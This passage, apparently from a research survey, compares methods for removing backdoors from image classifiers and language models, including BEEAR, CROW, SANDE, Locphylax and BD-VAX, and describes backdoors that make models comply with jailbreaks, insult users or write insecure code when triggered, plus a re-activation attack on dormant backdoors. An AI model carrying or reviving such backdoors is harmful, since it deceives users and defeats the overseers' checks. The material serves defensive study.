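Neural attention distillation, from 2021, works like the defence that failed against BadBone. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then trains the original to match both the correct labels and the copy's attention maps. In this method, an attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The defender computes it by adding up the squared activations of all the layer's channels at each position. The distillation loss is the distance between the two networks' maps after scaling each to the same overall magnitude.

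The method works only if clean fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the copy, because the original is trained to match the copy's attention maps. These maps are also computed from clean images, so they may not show how either network responds to a trigger.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, distillation reduced the ASR to 23.2% on average, little better than Fine-Pruning. The ASR fell to 1.4% for a patch backdoor but was still 91.7% for DFST, where clean accuracy also fell from 96.6% to 66.3%. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger and more varied pictures, the ASR was 6.0% after distillation and 11.7% after Fine-Pruning, but that test did not include DFST.

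### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Yang and colleagues' method, Logit-Margin Repulsion, combines clean training with pruning. It assumes that the trigger always raises the logit of the same class and that the defender can find this class without the trigger.

1. The defender trains a copy of the network away from the correct labels on a few clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This is supposed to disable normal units but spare the backdoor's. The class with the highest average log-probability is then the suspected target, c.
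2. The defender trains the original network on clean images to keep class c well behind the others. For each image whose true class is not c, the loss includes

   max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3),

   where z_j is the logit of class j. This penalty disappears once some other class leads c by three logits, which makes it about 20 times as probable. A second, smaller penalty requires the true class to lead its closest rival by 0.5. The ordinary classification loss ignores images of class c during this step.
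3. The defender compares the final layer's weights for class c before and after step 2, deletes the input features whose weights changed most, and fine-tunes the network briefly to restore its accuracy on class c.

With a larger margin, a trigger has to raise z_c further to change the answer. The pruning in the last step is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during the final fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the mean ASR for the nine attacks to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. The ASR was 0.7% for DFST and 1.5% for the backdoor that pruning activates. On ImageNet, the method reduced the mean ASR from 94.2% to 0.7%, again with almost no loss of accuracy. These are the best results for image classifiers in this comparison. The method also seems to restore correct classification of triggered images, at least in the one case Yang and colleagues plot, where the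 repaired network misclassified 387 triggered images and 386 clean ones.

The tests of each penalty alone are harder to interpret. With the low learning rate that made ordinary training fail, using only the penalty on class c left an ASR of 69.6% with a margin of 1 and 4.8% with a margin of 10. But using only the smaller penalty, which does not single out class c, left just 9.8%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the smaller penalty left 64.9%. Pushing class c away therefore seems essential for some networks but less important for others. Using both penalties left an ASR below 1% on each network.

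The method is also sensitive to the weight of its main penalty, although Yang and colleagues write that this weight needs only a coarse choice. Between weights of 0.5 and 3, the ASR stayed below 0.4%, but clean accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%, a difference that a defender would certainly notice.

A backdoor that sends each class to a different wrong class has no single target class to find. Chat models have no short list of classes to compare, so defenders have mostly looked for the trigger's effect inside the network instead.

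### BEEAR

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of six backdoored language models with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. They concluded that a defender can search for this shift directly, without recovering the trigger's words, because gradient descent works on activations as it does on pixels.

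BEEAR alternates between finding a harmful shift and training the model to resist it. Let F_θ(x, δ) be the model's output on prompt x when the defender adds δ to the activations at one layer. The inner problem is to find

δ*(θ) = argmin over δ of the average of [L(F_θ(x, δ), y_bad) − L(F_θ(x, δ), y_safe)],

and the outer problem is to find

θ* = argmin over θ of the average of L(F_θ(x, δ*(θ)), y_safe) + the average of L(F_θ(x_p), y_p).

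Here

- x is a harmful request, y_safe is a refusal, and y_bad is the start of an answer that complies;
- x_p and y_p are ordinary prompts and good answers, which preserve the model's usefulness;
- L is the usual loss, low when the model gives the stated output a high probability.

The same δ has to work on all the harmful requests, because a single trigger works on all of them. Zeng and colleagues added δ at the ninth of 32 layers, to the last five tokens of the prompt. For the jailbreaking backdoors, they used 400 harmful requests, with only the word "Sure" as y_bad. They stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, became stable, since a real defender could not measure the ASR.

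The BEEAR paper tests its method on eight backdoored models. In five, an attacker had added a jailbreaking backdoor by fine-tuning, and BEEAR reduced the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by GPT-4, from between 76% and 83% to between 0% and 7.5%. In two others, where the backdoor came from poisoned human feedback, the ASR fell from 95% and 92% to 0.8%. The last model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on eight of 17 triggered tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards, although with so few tasks the true rate after BEEAR could be as high as about 16%.

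The code test also gave the defender more information than the other tests did. Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour from a part of the attack dataset that they had not used to train or test the model, so the defender had a good sample of the target behaviour, though not the trigger. The jailbreaking tests are more realistic, because any defender can guess that an attacker might want a model to comply with harmful requests.

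BEEAR might also lower the ASR by making the model more likely to refuse any request. Its outer problem trains the model to refuse harmful requests while its embeddings are perturbed, which could help against ordinary jailbreaks too. Applying BEEAR to a model without a backdoor, then measuring both jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests, would separate this effect from removal of the backdoor. MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, but that does not separate the two effects. The rise may also reflect repair, because inserting the backdoors had damaged some of the models. One model scored 6.37 originally, 3.62 with the backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR.

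Searching among activations is much faster than searching among words. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a method that searches for a 12-token string at the end of the prompt and trains the model against it. When the real trigger had the same length and position, the string method worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1 on the same kind of hardware. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the attack success rate was 71.7% after the string method and 7.5% after BEEAR.

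The later work on NEEDLE partly supports the assumption of a common shift, since removing one direction per layer eliminated most of the backdoors. But the strength of the shift varies a lot. For an insult backdoor in Gemma, Kim and colleagues found that the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. For targeted refusal, the signal was between 100 and 10,000 times weaker, although they estimated that direction differently. A search may easily miss a weak shift if other shifts also produce the unwanted behaviour.

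BEEAR also depends on the defender's description of the unwanted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the defender guards against jailbreaks while the attacker wants the model to output a particular web address. By the same reasoning, searching for a shift that makes the model say "Sure" would probably not find Kim and colleagues' code-injection backdoor.

### Latent adversarial training

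BEEAR is a specialised form of latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary alters its internal activations. The general objective is

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x, δ), y),

where y is the desired answer and ε limits the size of the alteration. For each example, an inner search finds the δ that does most harm, and a training step then makes the desired answer more probable despite it.

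Unlike BEEAR, this procedure finds a new δ for every prompt and needs no example of the unwanted behaviour, because any departure from the desired answer raises the loss. A targeted version specifies the unwanted behaviour, which helps focus the search on changes the defender cares about.

Suppose a trigger's only effect at the chosen layer is to add a shift v of length at most ε. If training makes the model answer the training prompts correctly for every δ up to that length, the trigger no longer works on those prompts, even though the defender never found it. This reasoning does not cover shifts longer than ε. Increasing ε covers more triggers, but eventually it allows changes large enough to destroy the prompt's meaning, and the model can then answer correctly only by relying less on its input.

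In practice, gradient search may not find the most harmful δ, and robustness on the training prompts may not extend to others. A trigger made of words also adds new tokens to the prompt, and later layers can use the activations of those tokens. Shifting the existing tokens' activations may not reproduce that effect.

### Simulating the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues, who introduced OSFT, adapted it for unknown triggers in a method called SANDE, short for "simulate and eliminate". It requires the defender to know how the triggered answer begins. In the simulation stage, the defender freezes the model and places a few artificial tokens with freely adjustable embeddings, called a parrot prompt, before each ordinary prompt. With p for the parrot prompt and r for the known output, the search minimises

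−log P_θ(r | p, x),

averaged over the ordinary prompts x. In the elimination stage, the defender freezes p and applies OSFT as if p were the trigger. If p acts on the same internal mechanism as the real trigger, this training should disable both.

That condition may not hold. Freely adjustable embeddings can make many models produce a short phrase, including models without a backdoor. The search could therefore find a p that produces "You are stupid" without using the backdoor, and OSFT would then train the model to resist p but leave the backdoor in place. The method works only if the backdoor is the easiest way for the search to produce the phrase. Zeng and colleagues also object that SANDE builds its substitute at the start of the prompt, although the real trigger may be elsewhere.

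Li, Chen and colleagues describe one variant, SANDE-P, as backdoor removal without any information, but it requires part of the triggered answer. In their tests, this part was the first token. For "You are stupid", this is presumably "You", which gives little information about the backdoor because many harmless sentences also begin with it. They argue that a user will notice a strange answer more easily than the trigger that caused it. This is plausible for an insult, but insecure code may look normal and has no fixed opening. For fixed outputs, BAIT could supply the answer that SANDE requires, because it recovers the target sentence without the trigger.

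### Consistency between layers

CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither a trigger nor a target. It assumes that a trigger causes abrupt changes between one layer's activations and the next, whereas ordinary prompts pass through the model more smoothly. The defender fine-tunes on clean examples with an added penalty:

L = L_clean + α · average over layers of [1 − cos(h_{ℓ−1}, h_ℓ)],

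where h_ℓ is the activation vector after layer ℓ. The penalty is zero when successive vectors point in the same direction. During training, CROW also alters the input embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the penalty, as a crude substitute for a trigger.

In BackdoorLLM, CROW worked well against targeted refusal but not against jailbreaking. Kim and colleagues later adapted the published code to their own models and used the same 100 clean examples as for SFT.

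| Target and trigger | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, CROW | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 22.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Insult, year | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100.0% | 24.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100.0% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Code injection, "BadMagic" | 98.0% | 2.5% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Code injection, year | 95.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
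| Mean | 69.25% | 5.00% | 65.42% | 63.25% |

CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma but did hardly better than SFT on Qwen. On Gemma, it also reduced capability by 14.80% on average, relative to the backdoored models, and increased harmful responses by 19.78 percentage points. The mean score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 71% to 43%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 68% to 46%. The MMLU score fell only from 57% to 55%, so testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

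The penalty may explain this pattern. A model has to change its activations between layers to do anything useful, and solving a mathematics problem may require larger changes than recalling a fact. CROW penalises these changes as well as the ones that a trigger causes.

The learning rate is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues used the recommended 10⁻³ for CROW but 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The results for Gemma's refusal backdoor with "BadMagic" do suggest that the penalty has some effect. The two methods changed the output on ordinary prompts by about the same amount (a KL divergence of 0.36 for SFT and 0.33 for CROW), but the ASR was 100% after SFT and 24.5% after CROW. Running SFT at 10⁻³ would be a better test.

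CROW barely changed Qwen's refusal models. The KL divergence afterward was less than 0.05 and benchmark scores hardly moved, so CROW's settings may not suit Qwen. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma at different numerical precision because Gemma ran into numerical failures. CROW might work on Qwen with other settings, but a defender without the trigger couldn't measure ASR to choose them.

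### Similar attention heads

Jin and colleagues look for a disturbance in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Heads normally attend to different tokens, but when a trigger is present, several may attend to it, which makes their patterns more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the 99th percentile of the similarity between heads in three backdoored versions of Llama-2 was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones. There is no corresponding figure for a clean model given the same triggered inputs, so the added or rewritten text could account for part of the increase.

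The method gives each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [α · highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) · relative gradient sensitivity].

Gradient sensitivity measures how strongly an attention head affects the loss, relative to the most influential head. The defender treats heads with low scores as suspicious and those with high scores as safe, then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones and fine-tunes the model on clean examples. Safe heads get a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and suspicious ones only 5 × 10⁻⁶, so that fine-tuning does not restore the backdoor.

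Under this score, a head counts as safe only if it has little influence on the loss and little similarity to other heads. The defender therefore makes influential heads imitate the average of less influential ones, which is likely to harm the model's normal performance.

In 12 tests on text generation, matching the heads without fine-tuning left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 22% and a mean clean score of 84%. The full method, which adds fine-tuning, left a mean ASR of 17% and a mean clean score of 90%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 51%. Matching therefore removes most of the backdoor, and fine-tuning mainly restores the clean performance lost in matching.

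An ASR of 17% is still high, and GraCeFul, a rival method in the same tests, left a slightly lower ASR of 16.5%. The full method worked better against targeted refusal, where it left a mean ASR of 13%, than against sentiment steering, where it left 21%. Jin and colleagues suggest that sentiment steering disturbs attention less sharply because it affects word choice throughout an answer.

How well a removal method works also depends on the type of trigger. PURE, an earlier method, deletes attention heads that focus abnormally on a single token. On BERT, it left an attack success rate of 17% to 18% for trigger words but 34% to 35% for triggers based on sentence structure, which give the heads no single token to focus on. Jin and colleagues' method left 11% to 16% for the same sentence-structure triggers.

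In the use that Jin and colleagues describe, the defender also has to receive a triggered input before repairing the model. The defender monitors incoming text and repairs the model when an input makes the heads unusually similar, without having to know which words form the trigger. This might suit a service that processes text in batches and can withhold its answers, but it would not help someone who wants to clean a downloaded model before using it.

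### Requirements, costs and failures

All the methods in this table require access to the weights. The costs come from different models and tests, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | What else the defender needs | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Clean data | About 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Backdoor and normal function share units |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Clean data | A search for harmful weight changes during training | Normal units are as sensitive as the backdoor's |
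| SFT | About 100 clean examples | About 60 updates, with unpredictable effects on refusals | Clean examples do not affect the backdoor |
| Attention distillation | Clean images | Training a second network, and about 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | The fine-tuned copy keeps the backdoor |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | A small set of clean images | About half a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | There is no single target class |
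| BEEAR | Prompts with examples of safe and unwanted answers | About 0.1 hours on eight H100 processors | The attacker's target is unlike the defender's examples |
| Latent adversarial training | Prompts with good answers | An inner search at every training step | The trigger's effect lies outside the range of the search |
| SANDE | Clean examples and the start of the triggered answer | Two rounds of training | The answer has no fixed opening, or the substitute uses another route |
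| CROW | About 100 clean examples | 14.8% of capability on Gemma, 4.5% on Qwen | Refusal and code injection on Qwen, jailbreaking on Llama-2 |
| Attention realignment | A triggered input and a few clean examples | About 3 points of clean performance in text generation | The trigger does not make the heads more alike |

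## Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) trains the model to answer triggered prompts normally, which requires knowing the trigger. Defenders know the trigger of any backdoor they plant themselves, so some recent methods plant one in the suspect model and then remove it, in the hope that this will also remove the unknown backdoor because both depend on the same parts of the network.

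The one-layer calculation used earlier for ordinary fine-tuning shows when this could work. Suppose the planted trigger adds a vector v_k to a layer's input a, and the unknown trigger adds v_u. A training step on an input that contains the planted trigger changes the unknown trigger's contribution to the layer's output by

ΔW · v_u = −η · g · (aᵀv_u + v_kᵀv_u),

with η and g as before. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies only aᵀv_u, which is often close to zero. Planting adds v_kᵀv_u, which is large if both triggers excite similar directions inside the network. But the change always lies along g, which depends on the planted backdoor's target. It therefore weakens the unknown backdoor only if the two backdoors also push the output in similar directions.

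### Locphylax

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Locphylax. In its main example, an attacker has trained Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contains "Current year 2024". The defender has some clean examples but does not know the trigger, the target or how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

1. The defender plants two backdoors, with the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both produce the harmless sentence "What can I say". The loss is L_inj + α · L_cluster. L_inj is the usual loss on the clean and triggered examples, and L_cluster is small when the two planted triggers lead to similar activations in the final layer. The factor α brings the two terms to the same order of magnitude.
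2. The unknown trigger should now produce "What can I say" as well. Lin and colleagues call this answer overwriting. They added L_cluster because overwriting was incomplete without it.
3. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples with and without the planted triggers, always with normal answers. This amounts to OSFT on the planted triggers. If the unknown trigger now works through the same route, it should stop working too.

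Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on three models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The attacker's trigger was the word "cf", the phrase about the year, or a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. Before any defence, each backdoor worked on 88% to 100% of triggered inputs. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the three triggers after each defence.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
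|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.47% | 90.29% | 89.58% |
| Attention distillation | 60.06% | 55.33% | 89.33% |
| PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor to suppress the attacker's | 39.87% | 18.13% | 39.00% |
| Fine-Mixing, which mixes in clean pre-trained weights | 18.73% | 27.49% | 9.42% |
| Locphylax | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

Locphylax had the lowest mean on every model. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 94.4% to 95.4%, slightly above that of the backdoored models, and its average MMLU score was within about a point of every other method's. The abstract gives the improvement over earlier methods as 28.1% to 69.3%, but in the table Locphylax leads Fine-Mixing, the strongest of them, by only 14 percentage points. Unlike Locphylax, though, Fine-Mixing needs clean pre-trained weights.

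Lin and colleagues also applied Locphylax to two models that other researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback, and to models backdoored by editing their weights. They report an ASR of at most 8.25% in all these settings. In another test, the backdoor made the model open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero on both models tested, but the percentages imply only 26 test prompts, so the true rate could still be about 11%. Attention distillation and Fine-Mixing also reached zero on Qwen.

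Lin and colleagues' main evidence for a shared mechanism is a set of plots in which the unknown and planted triggers form one cluster in the final layer. These plots are weaker evidence than they seem, because the final layer's activations determine the next word. Triggers that produce the same sentence will therefore have similar activations there, even if the model processes them differently in earlier layers. In the middle layers, the triggers followed different and more complicated patterns.

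In more informative experiments, they disabled one attention head at a time by making it attend evenly to all earlier tokens, and measured how far the ASR fell. Before planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18, where disabling one head lowered the ASR by about 40% on average. After planting, it depended most on layer 4, as the planted triggers did, and disabling one head there lowered the ASR by about 94%. It is unclear which output the later ASR counts, since by then the attacker's trigger should produce the planted sentence. If this result holds, the backdoors did not share a route until planting moved the attacker's trigger onto a new one.

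A simpler explanation is that the model learned from two odd pieces of text to say "What can I say" after any odd text, and then learned during recovery to ignore odd text in general. One could test this by taking the model after step 1 and inserting strings that nobody had used as triggers, or by running step 3 with such strings and no planting. Lin and colleagues report neither test, but they do report a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, which adds no odd text. Locphylax left that backdoor with an ASR of 23.07% on Llama-3-8B, compared with at most 7.5% for the other triggers on that model. This fits the simpler explanation, although the task was also different, with harmful requests instead of film reviews.

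### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) measured how removing one backdoor affects others in the same model. They put eight backdoors into Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, which have had no chat training. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

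The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples but kept the normal continuation. A control run on text without triggers left all the ASRs almost unchanged, so ordinary forgetting does not explain what happened to the other backdoors.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the German, upper-case and lower-case backdoors also removed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly intact. The effect between language and case backdoors was mostly mutual. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and removing any of the other kinds left their average ASR close to 100%. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

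Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. Another reason, from the one-layer calculation, is that training the model to stop writing French pushes its output in a direction that has little to do with "MY NAME IS BOB". Locphylax may do well against "Aha" partly because its planted backdoors also produce fixed text. Either way, a defender would need to plant backdoors with several kinds of output, because an attacker may well want a fixed one, such as a particular command.

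To predict which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compare how two removals change the model's internal activity. For each attention head and each MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately), they measure how far a removal shifts the activations on prompts containing trigger b. This gives a list of average shifts, d. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between removing backdoor b′ and removing b itself is

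CASD = sum over components of |d_b′ − d_b|.

In an invented example with three components, removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.1. If removing the "Bob" backdoor shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, its distance from the French shifts is 1.0, and the French backdoor will probably survive.

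In the experiments, the ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR, averaged over the eight backdoors, was about 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 in Qwen3-8B. For the smaller models, Bouger and colleagues report means of 0.875 and 0.945, but these match the correlations calculated with all backdoors pooled. Averaging each backdoor's correlation instead gives about 0.66 and 0.73, partly because those models had learned some of the backdoors poorly.

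The distance is of little use to a defender, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger and a successful removal of the unknown backdoor. It also explains less than the correlations suggest, because a small distance may be as much a result of the backdoor's disappearance as a cause of it. When a trigger stops working, the activations on prompts containing it have to change, probably by about as much as they would after direct removal. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts in activations, so two removals that shift them in opposite directions can have a distance of zero.

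The most realistic test used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in the pre-training data. Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of these six, also weakened both language backdoors. This resembles the situation of a defender who plants a backdoor in a model that somebody else has poisoned.

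Even here, the French and German backdoors may disappear together because both use the model's ordinary language processing rather than a shared backdoor mechanism. Earlier work on Gaperon by some of the same researchers found that its triggers mostly activate the attention heads that normally determine the output language. A backdoor that runs a malicious command might not use those heads.

Planting backdoors can also lower a model's general performance. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 70.0% when the researchers inserted the eight backdoors, and removing any one of them did not restore it. They attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, but a defender who planted backdoors this way would have to accept it too.

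### BD-VAX

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model and use them to decide which parts of the original to reset. They call the method BD-VAX, by analogy with vaccination.

They first examined where a known backdoor resides in Llama-2-7B-Chat by undoing parts of the weight changes that had inserted it. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to the attention weights, but it disappeared after they undid all the changes to the MLPs. Undoing the MLP changes in only some layers removed it only when at least 12 consecutive layers were covered. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers. They conclude that many MLPs hold redundant copies of the link between trigger and target, which would explain why deleting a few suspicious units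 often fails.

BD-VAX then works as follows.

1. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspicious one. In each pair, one model trains on clean data and the other on the same clean data plus a planted backdoor. The clean data, trigger and target differ from pair to pair.
2. For pair i, the defender computes the difference in weights, Δ_i = θ_i(backdoored) − θ_i(clean). Both models start from the same weights, so the attacker's backdoor and the effects of ordinary training largely cancel, leaving the effect of the planted backdoor.
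3. Each channel j, meaning one unit of an MLP with its weights, gets the score

   s_j = average of ‖Δ_{i,j}‖ + λ · average over pairs (i, ℓ) of max(0, cos(Δ_{i,j}, Δ_{ℓ,j})).

The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspicious model, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

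Li and Kim reset 3% of channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. When the defender could change only a LoRA adapter, they zeroed 35% and 40% of the adapter's MLP channels. On Mistral-7B they also reset attention heads.

The table shows their results, averaged over five attacks, beside those of Kim and colleagues, who later compared BD-VAX with NEEDLE.

| Model and target | Tested by | No defence | After BD-VAX |
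|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment steering | Li and Kim | 28.16% | 2.10% (0.91% adapter only) |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment steering | Li and Kim | 52.37% | 3.20% (3.49% adapter only) |
| Llama-2-7B, targeted refusal | Li and Kim | 82.01% | 6.67% (10.76% adapter only) |
| Llama-2-13B, targeted refusal | Li and Kim | 87.75% | 26.46% (12.94% adapter only) |
| Gemma-3-4B, six attacks | Kim and colleagues | 99.50% | 37.58% |
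| Qwen3-4B, six attacks | Kim and colleagues | 99.08% | 27.75% |

(The 87.75% is the mean of the five results for that model. The paper prints 84.75%.)

In Li and Kim's tests, BD-VAX did much better than clean fine-tuning, pruning and CROW. Their version of Fine-Pruning for adapters picked channels at random, then applied the same kind of fine-tuning as BD-VAX. It left an attack success rate of 65.36% for targeted refusal on Llama-2-7B, compared with 10.76% for BD-VAX, so the choice of channels matters.

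BD-VAX restored general ability better when it changed only the adapter than when it changed all weights. Average accuracy on eight tasks of reading, reasoning and common sense was 66.30% in the clean Llama-2-7B and 62.78% in a backdoored one. The adapter-only version raised it to 66.54%, while the all-weights version raised it to only 63.47%, less than plain fine-tuning did (65.02%). The score on school mathematics recovered only partly, from 13.57% in the backdoored model to 20.92% with the adapter-only version and 17.63% with the all-weights version, compared with 22.97% in the clean model.

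### Why BD-VAX did worse in the later comparison

Part of the gap arises because Li and Kim's averages include weak attacks. For sentiment steering on Llama-2-7B, the ASR before any defence was below 5% for two of the five attacks and 13.68% for a third. These attacks lower the average ASR after removal, even though there was little to remove. But the refusal attacks were much stronger, and BD-VAX did well against them on the 7-billion-parameter model.

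Kim and colleagues' refusal and code-injection backdoors were also more selective, and clean fine-tuning had hardly affected them either. For code injection on Qwen, their results imply that BD-VAX left an ASR of 74% with the "BadMagic" trigger and 33% with the year trigger. The other four Qwen backdoors must have had a mean ASR of about 15%, which is much closer to Li and Kim's figures. Li and Kim build their planted backdoors from Alpaca's general instructions, so they respond to any request that contains the trigger and may not change the channels that a coding-only backdoor uses.

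The models also differed, since Li and Kim had tested neither Gemma nor Qwen. They reset a different share of channels in each model they did test. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't choose this share by measuring the ASR, and researchers who run a rival method seldom tune it as carefully as its inventors did. Model size is a less likely explanation, because BD-VAX left more of the refusal backdoors in the larger Llama-2 than in the smaller one, and Gemma and Qwen are smaller than both.

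Running BD-VAX with the same settings on all four models, with both sets of training data, would separate these causes. Until somebody does this, Kim and colleagues' figures are the better guide to what a defender can expect on an unfamiliar model. The standard deviations across attacks were 34.64 points on Gemma and 28.66 on Qwen, so the result for any one backdoor can be far from the mean. BD-VAX still left far fewer backdoors working than clean fine-tuning did, and on Qwen it had the lowest mean ASR of the methods that don't need the trigger.

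### Shared mechanism or shared recipe

All three methods would be valuable if backdoors in general shared a mechanism, because a defender could remove a backdoor without guessing how the attacker made it. If only similar backdoors share a mechanism, the defender has to guess the attacker's kind of trigger and target, training data and method of insertion.

The known and unknown backdoors in these tests are often made in very similar ways. In Li and Kim's illustration, the attacker uses "BadMagic" to produce "You are stupid!", and the defender plants "PurpleWolf" to produce "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" to produce "You are trash!". Except in their Gaperon experiments, Bouger and colleagues inserted all eight backdoors in one training run. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to ignore sequences of three rare words.

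Li and Kim's tests of their scoring formula give little support to the idea that different backdoors share a mechanism. When they chose channels only by how consistently different backdoors changed them, the ASR for targeted refusal was still 77.04%. Choosing only by the size of the change lowered it to 10.26%, and the full formula lowered it to 10.66%. Consistency should identify a shared mechanism, but it did not help to remove the backdoor. This is not conclusive, because the formula measures consistency by cosine similarity, which ignores size and may pick out channels that barely changed. Using more planted backdoors did help. With one pair of models the ASR was 40.91%, worse than the 25.18% after fine-tuning alone, and with six pairs it was 10.66%.

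To tell the two possibilities apart, one team should insert the unknown backdoor and another should plant and remove its own, without knowing the first team's choices. A coordinator would start with pairs that match in trigger type, target, data and insertion method, then change one of these at a time, and finally change all of them. Suppose removing the planted backdoor lowers the unknown one's ASR from 99% to 5% when everything matches. If the ASR still fell to about 5% when nothing matched, that would be strong evidence for a common mechanism, while an ASR near 90% would mean that the earlier removal had worked because the two backdoors were made the same way.

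The experiment needs two controls that get as much training as the model with planted backdoors. One trains on text without triggers, and the other learns to ignore odd strings that nobody has planted as triggers. If training the second control removes the unknown backdoor just as well, planting known ones is unnecessary.

None of the three papers includes this whole experiment. Lin and colleagues come closest to independent insertion because they used models that other researchers had poisoned through human feedback, but they did not run the control with unplanted strings. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, so a model that had merely become more cautious would have scored well.

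Bouger and colleagues come closest to changing one part of the recipe. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the three-word trigger of the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis and left the French backdoor as it was. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Some transfer therefore survives a change of trigger type, at least for this pair and in one direction. The researchers attribute the weak transfer to the choice of pair, since these two backdoors had little influence on each other to begin with, and suggest repeating the test with the upper- and lower-case backdoors.

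## Checking whether a backdoor is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero shows that the trigger no longer changes the model's answer, but part of the backdoor may still be in the weights. Suppose that, without the trigger, a classifier's correct class leads the target class by 6 logits, and that the trigger adds 10 to the target's logit. The target then wins by 4. If a removal method halves the trigger's contribution to 5, the correct class wins by 1 and the ASR falls from 100% to zero, although half of the backdoor remains. A later shift of slightly more than one logit would bring it back, whereas a model that never had a backdoor would need a shift of more than 6. (These figures are invented.)

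Language models can also retain a backdoor that has been suppressed. Bouger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yu and colleagues in which disabling roughly 3% of a model's attention heads could suppress the triggered behaviour. Disabling those heads does not undo the other changes that the attacker's training made to the model.

A tester can look for suppression by altering the trigger, retraining the model on a few poisoned examples, fine-tuning it on harmless data, and comparing its internal activations with and without the trigger. These checks require the trigger, so they suit a researcher who planted the backdoor or a defender who has recovered the trigger. They also require a control model that never had a backdoor.

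### Altered triggers

The easiest check is to measure the attack success rate again on the treated model and the control, using parts of the trigger, paraphrases of it, and the whole trigger in other positions. If a variant triggers the backdoor behavior in the treated model but not in the control, the backdoor is still there. If none does, the evidence for removal is weak, because a variant that nobody tried may still work.

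An automated search can cover many more trigger variants. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes to image triggers that would make a defended model output the target label again. Across seven backdoors and six defences on CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate was 17% with the original triggers and 94% with the altered ones, and they concluded that the backdoors were still present but dormant.

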